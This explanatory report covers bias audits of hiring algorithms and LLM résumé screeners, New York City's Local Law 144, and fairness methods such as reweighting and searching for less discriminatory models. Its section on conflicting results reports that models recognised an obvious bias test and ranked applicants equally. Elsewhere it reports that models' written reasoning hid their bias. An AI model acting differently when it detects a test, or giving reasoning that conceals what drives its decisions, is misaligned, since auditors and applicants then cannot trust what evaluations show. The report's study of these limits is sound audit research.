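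Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a significance test that starts from a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a tool is fair, the auditor must gather enough evidence to overturn that presumption. If the law presumes that it is unfair, the burden of proof falls on the company. Once a regulator has set the presumption and the significance threshold, statisticians can calculate how much evidence the audit requires.

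### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known evidence that a public audit can prompt change comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a black-box test in which face classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They accessed the products as any customer would and used photographs of members of parliament, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them in February 2018, naming the companies.

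For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
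| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | no data | 8.7% | no data | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | no data | 6.6% | no data | 22.5 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies did so after about six months. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, with IBM's dropping from 34.7% to 17.0%. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017, so the comparison can't show how much the named companies would have improved without the audit. Still, the timing and size of the improvements make it likely that the audit contributed.

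The improvement may not extend to other tasks. A 2019 US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms found that, when checking whether two photographs show the same person, they produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Results can also depend heavily on the auditor's choices. In its own retest, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below 17.0%, because it counted only cases to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence.

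### Matched-application tests

In a matched-application test, the auditor makes copies of an application that differ only in the name or another signal of group membership, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

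Gao and colleagues applied the method to language models by asking each model whether to invite a candidate to a phone interview. Most pairs of candidates get the same answer, so the evidence comes from the pairs that don't. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. In its simplest form, the significance test is:

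z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443 out of 24,024 pairs. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, and z is about 13.6, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. At the same rates, a test with 100 pairs would have produced a b of about four and a c of about two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Auditors therefore need thousands of pairs to measure small gaps reliably.

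Matched applications are good at detecting disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact. A tool that penalises long commutes would treat two applicants with the same address alike, even if Black applicants tend to live further away. Auditors need real applications to find that effect. For example, the 2025 paper *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* used real résumé data to compare language models with a specialised hiring model.

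### Audits of language models that screen résumés

The first large audits of language models mostly found that they favoured white applicants. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) had models write more than 2 million emails telling applicants the outcome, and the models tended to accept white applicants more often. In a 2024 University of Washington study, three models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time.

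Many later audits found gaps in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 6,006 real US job advertisements. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

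*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all the models favoured women. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected in post-training, when they adjust a trained model's behaviour, partly to remove bias. This hypothesis would explain why the direction of bias changed between model generations.

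The gaps also vary between combinations of race and sex. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, GPT-3.5 Turbo's penalty would lower a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points.

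*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the largest recent gaps in interview rates. The researchers gave models real résumés and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple version of the test. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps reached 12 percentage points. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

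For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. However, the versions also differed in wording, with men described as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test that changed only the name, title and pronouns, three of four models still gave the male versions higher estimates when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when it described a senior expert with fairness training. Most of the models were old, so these figures are weak evidence about current tools.

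Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear gap when they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated racial gap was 0.2 percentage points.

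Most of these gaps are too small to fail the four-fifths rule. If a model selects 50% of one group and 48% of another, the impact ratio is 0.96. A 12-point gap would lower it to 0.76, below the rule's 0.8 threshold. Small gaps can still affect many people when many employers use the same model. But the evidence does not support the general claim that current language models reject women or Black applicants much more often than equally qualified men or white applicants.

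### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different models, but the same model can also give opposite results. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when it scored résumés and men when it decided whom to interview. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for them. An audit should therefore test the same output that the employer will use.

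The wording of the job advertisement can also affect scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and found that advertisements with assertive language lowered women's scores. Language that emphasised cooperation partly reversed this effect.

Audits also differ in how they signal race. A model may not connect a name with any particular group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested whether models could infer a user's race from such signals. Depending on the set of names, GPT-5.2 recognised users with distinctively Black names as Black only 9% to 36% of the time. A test that changes only names could therefore miss a bias that appears when an applicant mentions, say, a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks found that mentioning such colleges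 was enough to produce gaps.

The order in which candidates are listed can affect their ranking as much as their race does. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who always lists one group first could mistake this advantage for demographic bias.

Models can also identify a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned bias. A test as obvious as the first cannot show how a model would treat applicants in normal use. The equal rankings do not prove that the models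 were hiding a preference, however, since the models also ranked applicants equally when only a hobby differed.

### What audits miss

An audit of a model alone leaves out most of the hiring process. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the auditing company Eticas.ai, note that such an audit may show who received a high ranking but not who got the job. They report that technical choices before the model runs and human decisions afterwards can both greatly affect the outcome.

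Results also go out of date when the model changes. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's smaller models favoured white-sounding names in 2023 and Black-sounding names in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026. If a vendor replaces the model inside a hiring tool, last year's audit may no longer apply, and the employer may not know unless the vendor has to announce the change.

A company can also choose favourable data. If its tool has an impact ratio of 0.72 for warehouse jobs and 0.95 for office jobs, it can pass by submitting only the office records. New York City's audit law for hiring tools does not specify which data to use. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the data in some published audits came from elsewhere, based on the population figures. Auditors generally rely on what the client gives them, and audited firms can manipulate tests.

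A client commissioning an audit can also look for an auditor likely to approve its tool, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues say that little prevents auditors of algorithms from making their audits easy to pass, and that an audit firm with strict independence rules may lose business. This can lead to "audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes a harmful tool look safe. Lam and colleagues would benefit from demand for more thorough audits, but their warning is more credible because they are criticising the incentives of their own industry.

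### Proposals for more reliable audits

Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", modelled on audits of company accounts. An independent auditor with standard training and accreditation checks a system against public criteria derived from a law or standard, and publishes at least part of the results. The audit report ends with a clear outcome. Auditors of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, must choose "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". New York's law, however, does not require a hiring tool to pass its audit.

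Public criteria and accreditation would make lenient audits easier to spot, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor. Some proposals address this by letting the government choose auditors, making them legally liable for false assurances, or barring them from selling other services to the same client. Financial auditing offers a precedent for outside supervision, since a dedicated board in the United States oversees the firms that audit listed companies.

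Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators re-examine a small random sample of audited systems in depth to discourage companies from submitting misleading data. The regulator would run each system with its developer and auditor, and check whether the data they submitted match how it works. Even a small sample could deter dishonest reporting if the penalties were high enough.

Auditors can also test their own methods. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend asking for decisions in several formats and planting an artificial gap to see whether the audit detects it. In the medical rankings, their method measured a planted gap of 0.5 places as 0.48 and one of 0.1 places as 0.08, but they could not distinguish the smaller result from zero. Reporting this limit shows readers how large a bias the audit could have missed.

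Accreditation will take longer to establish. In 2024, Lam and colleagues wrote that auditors learned largely on the job, and that the industry had not widely adopted any of the available standards.

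## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The software does not have to pass the audit, because the law relies on publicity. In theory, applicants will avoid employers with poor results, and employers who fear lawsuits or embarrassment will choose fairer tools.

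### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* that it covers jobs based at least partly in a New York office and fully remote jobs attached to one. The law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion. But a tool that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

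Whether the law covers a hiring tool depends on the words "substantially assist". Under the Rules of the City of New York, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two shops buy the same scoring tool. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on a skills test and an interview, so the law applies. The second bases 30% on the score and 35% on each of the others, so the law does not apply, although applicants can't see the difference.

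Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did.

### What the auditor must calculate

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require tests for age or disability. The employer must publish the results on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the number whose sex or race is unknown, the source of the data, the date of the audit, and the date the employer began using the tool. The city keeps no public collection of the audits.

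Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The department's guidance says that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows, although other discrimination laws still apply. In one example in the city's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.65 for Asian applicants, well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. An employer that published those figures and gave the required notices could keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144.

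The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of the city's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only combination of sex and race with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American and Alaska Native women, at 0.79. There are 17 of them, so the auditor could omit their ratio. The exception has a sound statistical reason, since selecting eight of these women instead of seven would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a careful reader can work out the missing ratio.

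For tools that only give a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. These shares can be equal even when one group dominates the top scores. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores. Filippi and colleagues consider that method unreliable because, like the median comparison, it does not capture differences across the whole range of scores.

### Notices and penalties

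At least ten business days before using the tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, objected in a comment on the draft rules that the wait would prolong staff shortages. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. Employers can avoid a separate wait for each job because the department lets them post one general notice on the careers section of their website and, ten business days later, use the tool for any job. However, candidates may then apply without ever seeing the notice.

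Candidates may ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability (Wright, Muenster et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses a tool without a valid, published audit counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Failing to give notice is a further violation, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fines apply per candidate, which would make them far larger.

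### Why an absent audit proves nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and the notices to candidates as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles.

| | Employers checked | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
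| No jobs open in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All employers | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of these employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool does not "substantially assist" its decisions. It may be waiting for an auditor, have put the report somewhere the students did not look, or have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a breach because they don't know whether the law applies to that employer. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

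Most of the employers were on the study's list because they had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouse or shop jobs. The students did not submit applications and would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Even so, the search was a fair test of whether the law informs job seekers, and it mostly does not. In some of the statements that students mistook for notices, the company said it did not use such tools. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

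None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a clearer report would not have let applicants compare the tool with human recruiters, because no law requires employers to disclose how biased their recruiters are. An applicant who avoids a tool with an impact ratio of 0.85 might instead be screened by a recruiter whose ratio is worse.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violated that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

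Hiding a poor audit result can cost an employer less than publishing it. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues also considered the risk of federal enforcement. That risk has probably fallen since the 2025 executive order on disparate impact, but applicants can still sue.

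### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is low, so this figure is less at odds with the nine in 386 than it seems. All the low ratios appeared in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone.

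The audits often lacked basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of them, although the law requires it, or the type of job in 62%. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools and so needed no new audit.

Missing information about applicants is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. The required ratios leave them out. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a published ratio of 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. Another 60 applicants, 15 of whom advance, did not state their sex. If all 60 are women, the women's selection rate is 60 of 160, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If the 60 are half men and half women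 who advance at equal rates, the ratio is about 0.91.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could move each published ratio. Let a be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of them who advance, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate must then satisfy:

s / (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

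For the women in the example, the limits are 45/160 and 105/160, or 28% and 66%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.56 to 1.31. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure rests on the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to the group being examined. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Both percentages show how many of the reassuring ratios the missing data could overturn, not how many tools are biased.

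The city forbids auditors to infer missing data on race or sex, for example from names. This avoids the errors such estimates introduce, but it leaves the ratios uncertain. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also calculate selection rates for the people whose group is unknown. In the example, a reader who knew that 15 of the 60 had advanced could rule out that none or all of them did.

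### Pooled records and invented applicants

An audit may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and each advances 500 of the men. Nine of them advance 480 of the women, and the tenth advances 300. The pooled impact ratio is 0.92, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.6.

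Readers of the published audits often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. For example, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published audits of HireVue tools with some identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues think probably came from the same analyses. Pooling data from several employers is useful when one employer has too few applicants for a reliable test, but it does not show how that employer uses the tool, and employers commonly set different cut-offs.

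If the auditor judges that there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the law allows "test data" instead. The department requires only that the report explain where these data came from. In the sample, 75% of reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make their source clear. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the scores of fictitious applicants. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough of them the impact ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. Another set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

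Despite these weaknesses, some companies drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor awarded passes even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had recorded a fail.

### How auditors experienced the law

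Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Most approved of the law's aims, but most also thought it a poor way to achieve them. One called it the "first pancake", which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

Auditors repeatedly had trouble getting data. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendors that build the tools often hold the records, and some refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same auditor said the rules on choosing data were so loose that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the firm would not do so.

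Other interviewees described practices that broke the rules. Auditors still inferred race and sex from names. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit and called it independent, although the city's guidance says that nobody who works for the employer qualifies as an independent auditor.

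The interviews also provide the best evidence that the law did some good inside companies. Clients who at first denied that their tools could be biased came to accept the results, which one auditor compared to going through the stages of grief. In some companies, the audit produced the first single document describing the system, which gave staff outside the technical team a way to question it. However, none of these accounts shows that an applicant was treated more fairly, and they come from people who sell audits and related advice and therefore have an interest in describing their work as useful.

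### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

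In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law, including those of the HireVue tools mentioned above. The 17 are potential violations, and nobody has yet confirmed them all. But the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison excluded employers that published nothing, where the most serious breaches are likely to be.

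The department relied mainly on complaints, and few came in. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even with a better phone line, some applicants would have trouble complaining, because the department asks for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

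In its reply, the city said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because null compliance would make such evidence hard to find even if breaches were common. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and interview companies or ask them to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, and it did not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

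By the summer of 2026, the city's record of the rules showed no amendment since they took effect in July 2023. In August 2026, the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* listed no enforcement actions, but it still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, so it is a poor guide to recent activity. Timko and Schmidt describe enforcement actions up to mid-2025 as rare. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

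### Design faults and weak enforcement

The law led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had avoided them even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants is unknown. Dropping a tool removes any bias in the software, but the recruiters who take over may be more or less biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias. The law has also given researchers previously private figures on commercial hiring tools, though these are probably a flattering selection.

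Stricter enforcement would correct some of the failures. The department could fine employers that let an audit lapse, omit the date of first use or pass off an internal review as independent. It could also require employers that claim an exemption to show how they weigh a tool's output, although checking this would mean examining each employer's hiring process.

Other failures are lawful, so enforcement would not remove them. An employer may rely on a pooled audit that does not show the employer's own results, publish a comparison at the median that is unrelated to its cut-off, and keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5. It can also avoid the law by giving the tool's score slightly less weight. These design faults seem more fundamental than the badly run complaint line, because an employer can follow every rule and still tell applicants almost nothing about their chances.

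Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would close the largest gap and make a missing audit much easier to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, which would stop them from quietly withdrawing an audit with bad results.

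A minimum impact ratio is harder to justify. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set one, though they concede it would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum would attach consequences to the audit, but small employers would sometimes fail by chance, and every employer would have a stronger reason to choose favourable data. It would make sense only with a significance test and much tighter rules on which records the auditor must use.

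## Technical methods for reducing bias

New York's law requires employers to measure bias in hiring tools but does not require them to reduce it. A developer who wants to reduce it can change the target the system predicts, the training data, the training objective, or the cut-offs that turn scores into decisions. The developer can also train many models and choose one with a smaller gap between groups.

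| Method | What it needs | Cost in accuracy | Uses the person's protected characteristic at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target | A better measure of what matters | Often small | No |
| Reweight the training data | Group membership of past cases | Usually small, but hard to foresee | No |
| Add a penalty or constraint to training | Group membership of past cases, and control over training | Grows with the strength of the penalty | Usually not |
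| Set a separate cut-off for each group | Group membership of every new case | The lowest for a given reduction in the gap, if scores are equally reliable for all groups | Yes |
| Search among many models | Group membership of test cases, and computing time | Little or none | No |

Developers measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, correcting for the bias can appear to reduce accuracy even when it improves decisions.

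### Changing the prediction target

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from US healthcare, where many hospitals and insurers use software to select patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Patients with the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. The software did not use race, and its target was the cost of each patient's future care.

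The software used cost as a substitute for illness, since sicker people usually need more care. Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and the software gave them lower scores. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. An audit that compared only cost-prediction errors would have found nothing wrong.

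To estimate how the bias affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the threshold were equally sick. This would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The difference is a measure of the bias and does not come from testing a new model.

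The researchers also trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer to test a target that combined health and cost. With that target, the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients over white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

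*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises that the original evidence came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The evidence is still a strong reason to check the target first, because the improvement did not require using race as an input or treating the two groups differently. But changing the target only works if data on a better one exist. Hospitals had data on illness, whereas an employer may have nothing better than supervisors' ratings, which can also be biased.

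When a model is trained to predict a biased target, more information can make its decisions worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives the example of predicting arrests as a substitute for crime. A person's address can help predict arrest, because of where police patrol, while being a poor predictor of whether that person commits crimes. Removing the address makes the model worse at predicting arrests, but can make it better at predicting crime.

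### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. A common formula gives each combination of group and outcome this weight:

weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Suppose a city investigated 100 citizens and 100 foreigners for benefit errors, and found errors by 40 of the citizens and 60 of the foreigners. Half of all cases involve citizens and half involve errors, but citizens with errors are only 20% of cases, so each gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.25. Each foreigner with errors gets a weight of 0.83. After weighting, both groups have the equivalent of 50 cases with errors, and nationality alone no longer predicts the outcome.

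Reweighting requires the developer to know the nationality of the people in the training data, but not of new applicants. It works with most types of model, but it only balances the overall totals. Other features can still combine into a proxy for nationality, and reweighting doesn't guarantee equal selection or error rates in the finished system.

### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model settings, written θ, that minimise the average prediction error L(θ). A fairness penalty adds a second term:

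minimise L(θ) + λ × |s₁(θ) − s₂(θ)|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the average scores of the two groups, and λ sets how much the gap between them matters relative to accuracy. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.12, and another has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the totals (error plus λ times the gap) are 0.212 and 0.214, so training selects the first model. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.224 and 0.218, so it selects the second. Choosing λ is therefore a value judgement, though it may look like a technical setting.

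A constraint sets a limit on the gap instead:

minimise L(θ) subject to |s₁(θ) − s₂(θ)| ≤ ε

The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and training finds the most accurate model that stays within it. The gap can also be a difference in error rates. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes one common condition, equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive and false positive rates. No choice of constraint avoids the conflict between fairness measures when base rates differ.

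When the model has no access to the protected characteristic, both methods can have the side effect of rewarding features that correlate with it. For example, to close a gap between men and women, training may add points for past part-time work because it is more common among women, whether or not it matters for the job. Men who have worked part-time then benefit, while women who haven't gain nothing.

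### Adjusting the cut-offs

A deployer can adjust each group's cut-off without retraining the model. In the earlier example of two bell curves, using the same cut-off for both groups passed 16% of the higher-scoring group and 10% of the other. Lowering the second group's cut-off by 0.3 standard deviations, the difference between the two averages, would pass 16% of each group.

Setting a separate cut-off score for each group keeps the ranking within each group, so it reduces the gap in selection rates with the least loss of accuracy if the scores are equally reliable for both groups. But the deployer has to know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently, and US law forbids using different cut-offs for employment tests based on race or sex.

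Lowering the cut-off for everyone avoids this problem. In the example, the impact ratio reaches 0.8 once the cut-off is low enough to pass about 60% of the higher-scoring group and 48% of the other. This method could suit an early screening stage where the next test is cheap, but not an employer with ten interview slots for 2,000 applicants.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Developers can often reduce a gap between groups without losing accuracy, because many models can be about equally accurate while making different decisions about individuals. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a linear model, which adds up weighted features. The two work differently but can be equally accurate. Retraining the same type of model from a different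 random starting point can also change its decisions.

Suppose a lender tests two models on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and already knows who repaid.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 60 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Group B approved | 40 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Approved borrowers who repaid | 85 | 85 |
| Approved borrowers who defaulted | 15 | 15 |
| Refused borrowers who repaid | 25 | 25 |
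| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The lender would make the same numbers of good and bad loans with either model, but only Model 2 passes the four-fifths rule. If the lender had trained only Model 1, it might have concluded that it could not narrow the gap without losing accuracy.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than their first one, unless the first happened to have the smallest possible disparity. Finding the least discriminatory model is much harder. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that several US federal and state regulators had already told firms to search for alternatives while developing their algorithms.

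*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats the search for a less discriminatory model as an optimal stopping problem. This addresses sceptics' objection that the search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. A firm keeps training models as long as the likely reduction in disparate impact justifies the effort. If each retraining is like a random draw, the chance that the next model beats all N earlier ones is 1/(N + 1), or 1% after 99 models. The paper also gives a procedure for putting an upper limit on the improvement the firm might be missing.

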